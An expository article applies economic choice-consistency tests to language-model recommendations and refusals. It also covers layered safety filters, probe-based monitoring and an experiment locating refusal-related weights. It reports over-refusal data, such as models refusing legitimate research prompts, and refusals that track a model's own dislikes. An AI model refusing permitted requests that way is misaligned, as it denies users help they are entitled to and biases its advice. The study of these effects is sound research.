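# Context-dependence and choice consistency of language model refusals

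## Basic ideas about menus, choices and refusals

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies offer these models to the public as assistants, and people ask them for decisions as well as facts, such as which laptop to buy, which applicant to interview or which of several treatments to try. Sometimes the assistant declines. Context-dependence is how much these replies change with circumstances such as the other options on the list, their order, the wording of the request and the earlier conversation. Choice consistency is how well many replies, taken together, fit one stable ranking of the options. Economists first used the idea of choice consistency to describe shoppers.

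Suppose a user with a headache asks an assistant whether to take ibuprofen, naproxen or paracetamol. The assistant may answer "paracetamol", which is an ordinary pick. It may answer "aspirin", which was not on the list. If the user has added "not sure" as a fourth option, it may select that. Or it may say that it cannot give medical advice, without recommending anything.

### Picks, abstentions and refusals

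A menu is the set of options on offer in one request, and a choice function is a rule that picks one option from every menu. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, write X for the set of all options, A for a menu (any non-empty subset of X) and c(A) for the option chosen from A. Because a choice function covers every menu, a full description of the assistant includes what it would recommend from each pair of painkillers as well as from all three. These are the four menus with more than one option, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible choice functions.

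The textbook definition requires c(A) to belong to A, which rules out the answer "aspirin". *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) drops this requirement because an AI system may misread the menu. In its example, a user asks for the most interesting paper on political polarization from the economics literature, and the system interprets "economics literature" too broadly and recommends a paper from a political science journal. Kops and Tsakas call a recommendation grounded if it comes from the menu. In their model, the system picks the best option from the menu as it interprets it, so it can pick something outside the actual menu even when its ranking of options is stable. The error then comes from misreading the request, and better training on what the request means could fix it.

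An abstention is the choice of an offered answer such as "unknown" or "prefer not to answer". Because that answer is on the menu, a choice function can include it like any other choice. A refusal is a response that declines the request, whether the model wrote it or a separate filter imposed it. It selects nothing from the menu, so the choice function has no value for that menu.

In practice, it isn't always clear whether a reply counts as a refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, had two other models sort each reply as complied, partial, refused or a request for clarification. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of language models on biology prompts, the refusal rate was 31.5% with unresponsive runs included, and 47.3% when partial compliance also counted as refusal. Anyone comparing refusal rates from two studies therefore needs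 to know what each counted as a refusal.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Researchers test for it with harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. Refusals are uncommon in everyday use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 2.3% for the language model Beam on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and rates of 4.3% and 2.7% for two other models with publicly available weights. Some of those prompts may have deserved refusal. In *RefusalBench*, three models flatly refused more than half of a set of prompts that the researchers had written as legitimate research requests. The two tests used different prompts and different models, so the gap is only suggestive, but a model with a low average refusal rate could still refuse very often on particular subjects.

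### Conditions that consistent choices satisfy

Contraction consistency, which the economist Amartya Sen called property alpha, is the simplest condition. An option that the assistant picks from a large menu should also be its pick from any smaller menu that contains it. In symbols:

If B ⊂ A and c(A) ∈ B, then c(B) = c(A).

Suppose the assistant recommends paracetamol from the list of three, and the user then finds that the shop has run out of naproxen. The assistant did not recommend naproxen, so its absence should not change the recommendation. An assistant that now switches to ibuprofen violates the condition.

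Contraction consistency is all that a stable ranking requires, provided the number of options is finite and each menu yields one pick. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by building the ranking. They take the pick from the whole set, remove it, take the pick from what remains, and repeat until nothing is left. The order in which options are removed is the ranking. When the highest-ranked member of any menu A was picked, every other member of A was still available, so contraction consistency makes it the pick from A as well. Conversely, choices that follow a ranking satisfy contraction consistency, because the best item in a set is also the best in any subset that includes it. Of the 24 choice functions for three options, six pass, one for each possible ranking. An assistant that chose at random from each of the four menus with more than one option would therefore pass a quarter of the time,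 which makes three options a weak test.

The weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP, compares menus even when neither contains the other. If the assistant picks x when y is available, it should never pick y when x is available. For two different options x and y:

If c(S) = x, y ∈ S and x ∈ T, then c(T) ≠ y.

An assistant breaks WARP if it recommends paracetamol from {ibuprofen, naproxen, paracetamol} but ibuprofen from {aspirin, ibuprofen, paracetamol}. Both menus include ibuprofen and paracetamol, so the two choices reveal opposite preferences between them.

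Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, note that WARP and contraction consistency are equivalent when each menu yields a single pick. In the painkiller example, both menus can be shrunk to the pair {ibuprofen, paracetamol}. Contraction consistency then requires the assistant to pick paracetamol from that pair, given its choice from the first menu, and ibuprofen, given its choice from the second. It cannot do both, so a breach of WARP always involves a breach of contraction consistency somewhere. The two conditions are no longer equivalent when a request allows several answers, as in "give me a shortlist". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences explains that WARP then also requires that if two options both make the list from a small menu, either both or neither must make the list when the menu grows.

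Transitivity is a condition on the ranking itself. If x ranks above y and y ranks above z, then x ranks above z:

If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z.

If an assistant recommends paracetamol over ibuprofen, ibuprofen over naproxen, and naproxen over paracetamol, its choices form a cycle, and no ranking fits all three. Whichever drug it then picks from the full menu violates contraction consistency, because the assistant recommends another drug over that one when offered only the two.

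The traditional argument that cyclic preferences are harmful is the money pump. Someone who pays a dollar to swap a for c, another to swap c for b and a third to swap b for a ends up with a again, three dollars poorer. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that the trick works only on someone who doesn't notice it, and they leave the reader to judge how persuasive the argument is.

So far each menu has had one fixed answer. Language models usually generate text with an element of chance, so it often makes more sense to speak of the probability of each pick. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, is the matching condition: the odds between two options do not depend on which others are on the list. For all menus S and T that contain both x and y:

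P(x | S) / P(y | S) = P(x | T) / P(y | T).

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a formula from this requirement in 1959. Each option i has a fixed positive strength v(i), and its probability of being chosen from menu S is its share of the menu's total strength, P(i | S) = v(i) / Σ v(j), where the sum runs over all j in S. If paracetamol has strength 3, ibuprofen 2 and naproxen 1, their probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Removing naproxen raises the probabilities of paracetamol and ibuprofen to 3/5 and 2/5, but the odds between them stay at 3 to 2.

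IIA is known to fail when two options are nearly identical. Rodríguez, in *The Conditional Logit Model*, gives the standard example. Half of a town's commuters take the train, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus, and the bus riders don't care about colour. The odds of train to red bus are 2 to 1. If the town withdraws the blue bus, its riders would presumably switch to the red one, leaving commuters evenly split between train and bus. But IIA requires the odds to stay at 2 to 1, so it predicts that two thirds of commuters will take the train. A background paper on the Nobel Prize (2018) site, about the 2000 award in economics, credits Gerard Debreu with first raising this problem in 1960. The commuters are behaving sensibly, and IIA is too strict for close substitutes. Violating IIA is therefore weaker grounds for criticising someone's choices than a cycle is.

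Rubinstein and Salant use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA) as a name for contraction consistency, while studies of choice probabilities use it for the condition on odds. If adding naproxen to the list moves an assistant's odds of recommending paracetamol rather than ibuprofen from 3:2 to 5:2, the assistant violates the condition on odds, even though its most likely recommendation is the same as before.

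### Inferring a ranking from choices

Economists use these conditions to infer preferences from choices. In the revealed preference approach, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, an observer ignores what choosers say about their tastes and looks at what they pick. If someone picks x when y was also available, the observer records x as ranking at least as high as y. Enough of these records either form a ranking or contradict one another. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends the idea to purchases under a budget. For a language model, this means that a statement such as "I have no preference between these brands" is much weaker evidence than a few hundred recommendations.

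The observer recovers a ranking that describes the choices but may not be the reason for them. Rubinstein and Salant imagine an employer who receives the files of candidates A and B in a pile, in alphabetical order, and chooses A. The employer takes whichever file is on top without opening either, but an observer could infer a preference for A. Language models can also favour a position in a list. Rubinstein and Salant also observe that if economists treated a person as a robot that takes in a description of the options and puts out a choice, consistency would be a property of the procedure and would have no mental meaning. This approach suits the study of language models because one can test whether recommendations fit a ranking without settling whether the model wants anything.

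### Changed options, changed presentation and chance

Menu dependence, in the strict sense, is a change in how two options rank when other options are added to or removed from the menu. It is only one of several reasons why two replies from the same assistant can differ. Osborne and Rubinstein report a clear example from an online experiment with people. About 1,300 participants chose between camera A (average rating 9.1, 6 megapixels) and camera B (8.3, 9 megapixels), and 52% chose B. The experimenters then added camera C (8.1, 7 megapixels), which is worse than B on both counts. Only 2% chose C, but B's share rose to 68%.

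The same set of options can also be presented in different ways. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) separate the options from their presentation by writing a choice situation as a pair, where A is the set of options and f is the frame, meaning anything observable that should not matter to a rational assessment but still affects the choice. The order of names on a ballot and the retailer's default are both frames. Wording can have a large effect. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's experiments, participants chose between two roulette wheels, and about half took the one with slightly worse prospects. When the experimenters described the same two gambles with one colour on each wheel split into two, which made the comparison obvious, 93% chose the better wheel.

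Salant and Rubinstein warn that not everything surrounding the options is a frame. If the user with the headache mentioned a stomach ulcer earlier in the conversation, the assistant has good reason to suggest something other than ibuprofen, because the relevant facts have changed. Other earlier turns are harder to classify. Jordan found that some models grant the same request, in the same words, more often when they have just refused a larger version of it, while others grant it less often.

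A model can also give different replies to exactly the same text by chance, because it draws each word at random from a set of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small open models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between seeds. Some of this variation is due to labelling errors, and larger commercial models may be more consistent. Instability also varied by topic. In a closer analysis of one model, nearly nine in ten requests for copyrighted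 text were unstable, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were.

Random variation is easily mistaken for menu dependence. If an assistant recommends paracetamol over ibuprofen 70% of the time, regardless of context, its answers to the same question asked twice will differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. A tester who changed the menu between the two questions would probably attribute the difference to the menu. To avoid this mistake, testers can repeat each menu and vary the order of its options. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied a commercial service that returns a probability for each option on a list. They balanced the order of the options, repeated identical calls, and subtracted the disagreement between those calls from the apparent effect of an added option.

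Users whose question is refused may well conclude that the subject is off limits, and those who get a recommendation will assume that the assistant would make the same one tomorrow with one more product on the list. Companies make a similar assumption. Rajput and colleagues describe how companies log the probabilities from such services, compare them across calls and set thresholds on them, which assumes that an option's probability doesn't depend on the other options listed. Safety testers often try each prompt only once. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Larsen tested, a single reply matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one, so testing each prompt once at temperature one would mislabel roughly one prompt in ten.

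## How choice consistency is tested and scored

Economists often test choice consistency with budgets. A chooser gets some money and a list of prices, and buys any combination of goods they can afford. Each purchase is informative because the chooser turned down every other combination that cost the same or less. The experimenter then changes the prices and repeats the test.

### Purchases under a budget

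Suppose a shopper has 10 dollars to spend on two goods that cost 1 dollar and 2 dollars, written as prices (1, 2). The shopper buys the bundle (2, 4), meaning two units of the first good and four of the second, for 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 dollars. Later the prices change to (2, 1), and the shopper spends 10 dollars on (4, 2). Each time, the shopper buys more of the more expensive good. At the first prices, (4, 2) would have cost only 8 dollars, so the first purchase reveals a preference for (2, 4). At the second prices, (2, 4) would have cost only 8 dollars, so the second purchase reveals the opposite preference.

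GARP (the generalized axiom of revealed preference) extends this check to any number of purchases. Write xₜ for the bundle bought at prices pₜ, and pₜ · x for the cost of a bundle x at those prices. If pₜ · xₛ ≤ pₜ · xₜ, the chooser could have afforded xₛ but bought xₜ, which reveals that xₜ ranks at least as high as xₛ. These comparisons can form chains, so if xₜ ranks at least as high as xₛ, and xₛ at least as high as xᵣ, then xₜ ranks at least as high as xᵣ. GARP then requires:

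If the purchases reveal, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that xₜ ranks at least as high as xₛ, then pₛ · xₜ ≥ pₛ · xₛ.

In other words, the chooser should never buy xₛ when xₜ, which ranks at least as high, was cheaper.

Economists use GARP because of Afriat's theorem, which says that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a utility function (a rule that gives every bundle a number) under which each purchase was the best affordable one. The function can always be continuous, increasing and concave, which roughly means that the chooser wants more of each good and likes mixtures. Andrews (2026) stresses the "if and only if" in *Revealed Rationality*. Once a model's purchases satisfy GARP, no further test of the same data can show that they are incompatible with maximizing a utility function. Passing does not show that a model gives good advice, since an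 assistant that reliably favoured its developer's products could also pass.

The critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, measures how far a set of purchases falls short of consistency. Bundle xₜ counts as revealed to rank at least as high as xₛ only if xₛ would have cost at most a fraction e of the money spent on xₜ, or pₜ · xₛ ≤ e × (pₜ · xₜ), where e is between 0 and 1. The CCEI is the largest e at which the violations disappear. The shopper spent 10 dollars each time and could have bought the other bundle for 8. With e above 0.8, the two purchases still conflict. At e = 0.8, the reduced budget of 8 dollars covers the other bundle but leaves nothing to spare, so the conflict disappears and the CCEI is 0.8. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) interprets a score like this as wasting up to 20% of the budget through inconsistent choices.

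A single bad pair of purchases can determine the CCEI for a long series, because one value of e has to remove every violation. The CCEI can also equal 1 when the choices violate GARP. Suppose a shopper buys (1, 3) at prices (1, 1), when (3, 1) would have cost the same, and then buys (3, 1) at prices (2, 1), when (1, 3) would have been cheaper. These choices violate GARP, but the first comparison is a tie, so it drops out as soon as e falls below 1. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the tester draws the prices at random from a continuous range, each choice depends only on that round's prices and income, and the chooser spends the whole budget.

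Andrews also discusses money pump indices, which measure how much money a trader could make from a shopper's inconsistent choices. The trader could buy (4, 2) for 8 dollars at the first prices and sell it to the shopper for 10 at the second, then buy (2, 4) for 8 at the second prices and sell it for 10 at the first. The trader would gain 4 dollars on sales of 20. Unlike the CCEI, these indices are positive exactly when GARP fails, but they can jump after a tiny change in a choice. Andrews prefers the smoother CCEI partly because 1 − CCEI could also serve as a penalty in training.

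### Comparing models with random choosers

A high score means little if random choices would also have earned it. A shopper who picks a point uniformly at random on each of the two budget lines violates GARP only if each bundle was affordable, with money to spare, when the other was chosen. Each of these two conditions holds a third of the time, so random choices violate GARP in only 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of cases, which makes two budgets nearly useless as a test.

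*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, the model that then powered ChatGPT, on 25 budgets with random prices. The researchers told it to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods. The four pairs of goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. They ran each set of 25 choices 100 times, for 10,000 choices in all, and gave the same tasks to 347 people in the United States. Of the random choosers they simulated on these budgets, 99.9% violated GARP.

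GPT-3.5 did better than the people. Between 81 and 95 of its 100 runs had no violations, depending on the kind of goods. But its scores fell when the researchers presented the same tasks differently. In one variation, they replaced "1 point = X units" with "Y points = 1 unit", which leaves the affordable bundles unchanged. In another, the model picked from 11 listed bundles on the budget line instead of naming its own.

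| Goods | People, original format | GPT-3.5, original format | GPT-3.5, reworded prices | GPT-3.5, 11 listed bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or other | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

*Average CCEI in the experiments by Chen and colleagues*

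People's scores also fell, but by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an unfamiliar format GPT-3.5 may have fallen back on common phrases such as "50-50 split", or on the first or last option. In the original format, it very reliably bought less of a good as its relative price rose, but it barely did so for the risky assets once the prices were reworded. The near-perfect scores therefore come from one model and one way of writing prices. Andrews adds that two goods and a limited number of budgets make a fairly easy test. With two goods, any cycle implies a direct conflict between two of the purchases, so the experiment could not detect the longer cycles that can occur with more goods.

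*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) adapted the method to moral questions. In October 2024, Seror asked 39 models to rate their agreement with five statements on a scale from 0 to 5. One statement was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. The models answered without restrictions in the first round. In each of the next 160 rounds, they chose from 100 options, each a complete set of five answers. All the options in a round satisfied the same budget-like constraint, in which moving one answer up or down the scale used twice as much of the budget as moving any of the others. The constraint changed from round to round, so the models had to make different trade-offs.

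The CCEI scores ran from 0.167 to 0.417. Comparing them with GPT-3.5's far higher scores is misleading, because the 100 options were selected at random and may have left out the answers a consistent model would have chosen. Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated random choosers who faced the same lists of options as that model. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 1B both scored 0.333, but 30% of GPT-4o's random choosers scored at least that high, compared with only 4.5% of Llama's.

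Seven of the 39 models beat 95% of their random choosers, and two of those beat 99%. About two models would beat 95% by luck, so there is some evidence of stable rankings. But 30 models failed to beat even 90%, and several chose "Option 1" every time. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might well do better.

### Choices that vary by chance

GARP treats each purchase as a fixed choice. When the same request can produce different picks, testers can test whether the picks fit a random utility model. In such a model, the chooser randomly draws a ranking from a fixed distribution for each choice, then takes the highest-ranked option on the menu.

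Random utility allows patterns that no single ranking could produce. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to use each of these rankings:

- paracetamol, ibuprofen, naproxen
- ibuprofen, naproxen, paracetamol
- naproxen, paracetamol, ibuprofen

The model will recommend paracetamol over ibuprofen, ibuprofen over naproxen, and naproxen over paracetamol, each two thirds of the time. Its most common picks form a cycle, although every individual pick follows a ranking.

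Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models with publicly available weights repeatedly compare every pair among 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. For nearly every model and task, the researchers could rule out a fixed score for each item plus independent noise. (They use "random utility" only for that narrower model.) A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. For the runaway car, the estimated number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The researchers present these results as descriptions of behaviour and do not claim to have found separate rankings inside the models.

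Random utility does rule some patterns out. One consequence is regularity, which means that adding an option never raises the probability of an option already on the menu. For any menu A, any x in A and any new option z:

P(x | A ∪ {z}) ≤ P(x | A).

The proof is that any ranking that puts x above everything in the larger menu also puts x above everything in the smaller one. The rankings that lead to x on the larger menu are therefore a subset of those that lead to x on the smaller menu, and cannot have a higher total probability. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example of a violation, in which adding z raises the probability of x from 0.45 to 0.55, and notes that no mixture of choosers who each follow a fixed ranking could produce that result. A tester who pools many conversations with an assistant therefore can't explain such a rise by saying that the assistant used different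 rankings in different conversations.

The same argument applies to refusals. An assistant can decline any request, so treat refusing as an option r that is always available. A random-utility chooser refuses when r ranks above everything on the menu. If r ranks above ibuprofen, paracetamol and naproxen, it also ranks above ibuprofen and paracetamol. So:

P(refuse | A ∪ {z}) ≤ P(refuse | A).

Suppose the assistant refuses 30% of the time when the user lists ibuprofen and paracetamol. If its choices follow a fixed distribution of rankings, adding naproxen can turn some of those refusals into recommendations of naproxen, but it cannot raise the refusal rate above 30%. If the rate does rise, no fixed distribution of rankings explains the assistant's behaviour. That need not be a fault, because the added option may change what the assistant can infer about the user.

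### Six scores for language models

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) connects random utility to how language models produce text. A model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score uᵢ and picks token i with probability exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ), where τ is the temperature. The paper shows that this is equivalent to adding independent noise from a particular distribution to each score, with the temperature setting the size of the noise, and picking the token with the highest total. Within one prompt, a language model is therefore automatically a random-utility chooser over tokens. But adding an option to the menu changes the prompt, and the model computes new scores, so regularity can still fail from one menu to another.

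Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a measure of risk, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They used the probabilities of these answers to compute six scores, each ranging from 0 to 1.

| Score | What earns a 1 | Lowest of 12 models | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is always one of the labels offered | 0.758 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.000 |
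| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely picks | 0.000 (three models) | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with higher return and lower risk is the likelier pick | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Choices among three portfolios form no cycle | 0.857 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Between a better and a worse portfolio lies one the model rates equal to a third | 1.000 | 1.000 |
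| IIA | An inferior third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 (Gemma 4 31B) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

A model that chose at random in each pair would score about 0.5 on monotonicity and transitivity, so scores near 1 are meaningful. The perfect continuity scores are less meaningful, because the test uses only paths whose two ends the model already ranks on opposite sides of the third portfolio. A crossing somewhere between those ends is therefore expected.

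Most models strongly favored one label when the portfolios were identical. Buchanan and Foster note that this does not hurt the investor, who gets the same portfolio either way. For most of the other scores, they presented each menu in both orders and averaged out the effect of position. That is the right way to look for an underlying ranking, but a user who asks once, in one order, gets an answer without that correction. The models also had to answer without reasoning first.

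### What to do with refused trials

When a model refuses, the tester can drop the trial, count refusing as a choice, or analyse refusals separately. The consistency score can depend heavily on this decision.

Chen and colleagues dropped invalid answers, which made up 4.7% of replies at temperature 0.5 and 9.8% at temperature 1. Seror sent each request up to three times and left the round blank if none succeeded. Dropping a purchase can remove conflicts but cannot create them, so it either raises the CCEI or leaves it unchanged. For example, dropping either of the shopper's two purchases would raise the CCEI from 0.8 to 1. Seror's two best-scoring models answered only 133 and 138 of the 160 rounds, while most models answered all of them. The simulated random choosers skip the same rounds, which corrects for part of this effect, but not for a model failing to answer specifically in the rounds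 where its choices would have conflicted.

Dropping refusals can also hide a violation of regularity. Suppose a tester makes each of two requests 100 times and gets these replies:

| Reply | Ibuprofen and paracetamol offered | Naproxen added |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | 45 | 24 |
| Paracetamol | 45 | 24 |
| Naproxen | – | 12 |
| Refusal | 10 | 40 |

With refusals excluded, adding naproxen lowers ibuprofen and paracetamol from 50% of the answers to 40% each, and naproxen takes the other 20%. A random-utility chooser could easily produce that. But the refusal rate rises from 10% to 40%, which no random-utility chooser could produce if refusing counts as a choice. Excluding refusals cannot make consistent choices look inconsistent in this way, because if adding an option raises neither the refusal rate nor the probability of any existing pick, no existing pick's share of the answers can rise.

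Some researchers treat declining as one of the choices to be analyzed. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to diagnose a patient as ill, diagnose the patient as healthy, or defer. From the answers, they estimated the penalty each model implicitly attached to a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral. Suppose these penalties are 1, 4 and 0.5, and the model puts the probability of illness at p. The expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing illness and 4p for diagnosing health, so the model should defer when p is between 0.125 and 0.5. Dropping the deferrals would remove the cases that show how the model weighs caution against error.

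Other studies separate refusals from choices. In Buchanan and Foster's study, any answer that isn't one of the offered labels lowers the completeness score, and only valid answers are used to estimate risk attitudes from sampled choices. Low completeness doesn't always mean refusal, since a model may begin its answer with a formatting symbol. Chawla and colleagues note that models often decline to choose between hard alternatives or respond that they are picking at random. The researchers represent this as a coin flip that replaces the ranking in a fixed share of comparisons. This formula is convenient, but it assumes that, within each ranking, coin flips are equally common for every pair of items.

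Evidence from donation advice casts doubt on that assumption. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied five unnamed leading models. They first measured each model's preferences among 72 entities by asking about all 2,556 pairs. Separately, they asked which of two entities a user should donate to. When a model refused, they repeated the request up to 100 times and counted the attempts. All five models needed more attempts for entities they ranked lower. The preference ranking and the ranking by attempts had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Refusals were especially frequent when both entities ranked low in the model's preferences.

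Slama and colleagues first counted each request that never got an answer as 101 attempts, then repeated the analysis without these requests and without one model that had failed to answer 37% of the time. The pattern held for the other four models. Three models said that donating was a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals involving the least-liked entities, compared with 96% to 99% for the best-liked. The refused requests were not a random sample, but the study doesn't prove that dislike causes refusal, because controversy could make an entity both less liked and riskier to recommend.

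Dropping refusals could distort a consistency score. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about well-liked charities and 20% of questions about disliked ones, and its answers agree on repetition 90% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second. With equal numbers of questions, the average over both groups is 75%. But four fifths of the answers concern well-liked charities, so a tester who drops refusals will report 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. Repeating a question until the model answers fills the gaps, but treats an answer that took 60 attempts the same as an immediate one.

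Replacing refusals with guessed answers can overstate consistency. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, leaves refusals out of its main analysis, then checks the results by replacing each refusal with the most common answer to that question. This is a sensible way to check a conclusion but would be a poor way to measure consistency. If a model answers 70 of 100 repetitions of a question, 42 one way and 28 the other, its most common answer has a 60% share. Counting the 30 refusals as that answer raises the share to 72%.

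Scoring refusals as ordinary answers can also mislead. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. They then scored the responses with standard tools for detecting biased text, including one that searches for words from a list of biased terms. Without refusals, the North Korean responses scored 2.16 times as high as the American ones on this tool. Including refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, because short refusals contain few of the listed words, so the group refused more often appeared to be treated less badly. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in completed answers, with a third category for replies that begin with a disclaimer and then answer.

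### Measuring run-to-run variation

Chance alone can produce an apparent violation of regularity. Suppose an assistant refuses 30 of 100 requests when it has two options and 36 of 100 when a third is added. The standard error of the difference is about 6.6 percentage points, so a gap of 6 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 requests for each menu, the standard error falls to about 2.1 points, and the same gap would be hard to explain by chance.

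Finding a model's usual response to a single prompt takes fewer repetitions. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen recommends one reply at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. The measured variation also depends on which model labels the replies. In Larsen's data, 32% of prompts to Llama received more than one label across 20 replies with one model as judge, and 27.3% did with another. A tester who compares menus should therefore use the same judge for all of them and check how often that judge changes its label for the same reply.

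Refusal rates can also vary with when a model is tested and which settings are used. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes two questions on veterinary topics that Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing partway through the study. The model refused none of 480 trials when it had a fixed allowance for reasoning before the answer, but between 471 and 479 when reasoning was switched off or set to low effort. If a tester ran the short menus before such a change and the long menus after it, the added options would appear to cause nearly all of the refusals. Alternating the menus within one session, with identical settings, avoids this error.

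## Where a refusal is decided

Companies often put separate filters around a language model, and Jordan distinguishes three points at which a request can fail. An input classifier can stop the request before or during the model's answer, the model can decline in its own words, and an output filter can block an answer after the model generates it. Some products also have a fallback model that answers instead when a filter flags the request.

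### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a pharmacology student asks Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 whether ibuprofen, naproxen or paracetamol is hardest on the liver. Anthropic's filters cover toxicology, among other subjects, so a filter might flag this harmless question.

The input classifier acts first. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of the user. A web page the assistant looked up could therefore trigger a block when the student's own words would not.

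The classifier may also use information from inside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the cybersecurity filter on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. A small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity in all traffic. When the probe detects something suspicious, a second language model reviews the conversation, and the filter uses both results to decide whether to block it. The block can come after many turns. In one test, the model had up to 300 turns to build a working attack on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

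Anthropic's products report a block in different ways. Its apps show the user a notice. Developers who use the model through its programming interface (API) get a response that registers as successful, with the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories that can accompany this stop reason: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, and general harms. Sometimes the category is blank. If the block comes partway through an answer, Anthropic tells developers to discard what has already arrived.

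If the classifier lets the question through, the model decides how to respond based on the conversation and any instructions from the company running the service. It can answer in full or in part, ask what the student needs the information for, or decline and explain why. Jordan compared the two judge models' verdicts on the replies with the results of a simple search for phrases that often open a refusal. For GPT-5 mini, the search found a refusal rate of 32.8% and the judges found 20.9%, because the model often opens with such a phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which tends to decline more conversationally, the search found 7.0% and the judges 11.5%.

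An output filter checks the finished answer, so it can catch harmful details that the request didn't reveal. Output filters acted very rarely in Jordan's tests, blocking three answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and one from Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* also describes classifiers that cut off an answer while the model is streaming it to the user.

When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.2 in one of Anthropic's apps, the app usually resends it to a less capable model, tells the user about the switch and labels the answer with that model's name. Developers using the API have to turn this feature on. The fallback model has its own safety systems, so the student could still get a refusal.

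Streaming and server load can also affect what the student receives. If a filter cuts off a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text that has already appeared. Without streaming, it starts again from the question alone. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal.

### How a model comes to refuse

Inside the model, refusing is a learned behaviour. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information at each position. Both use weights, numbers that the model learns in training. The model first learns general language and knowledge. It mostly learns when to refuse in a later phase, which adjusts the same network that produces its recommendations.

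Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tried to find the weights responsible for refusals. They used two pairs of small models with publicly available weights. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had been through safety training. The researchers copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other and counted how many harmful prompts the hybrid refused. They used 30 prompts from each of three test sets, all of which the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered.

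Copying the MLP weights restored far more refusals than copying the attention weights. In the first pair, based on Qwen models, the MLP hybrid refused 19, 17 and 27 of the 30 prompts in each of the three test sets, while the attention hybrid refused 5, 2 and 10. In the second pair, based on Llama, the MLP hybrid refused 21, 4 and 17, and the attention hybrid refused 5, 0 and 0.

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers. Starting from the model without safety training, they repeatedly added whichever block restored the most refusals. They ran this search six times, once for each combination of model pair and test set, and each time the first block they added was layers 8 to 11. These layers lie about a third of the way through the two networks, which have 28 and 32 layers.

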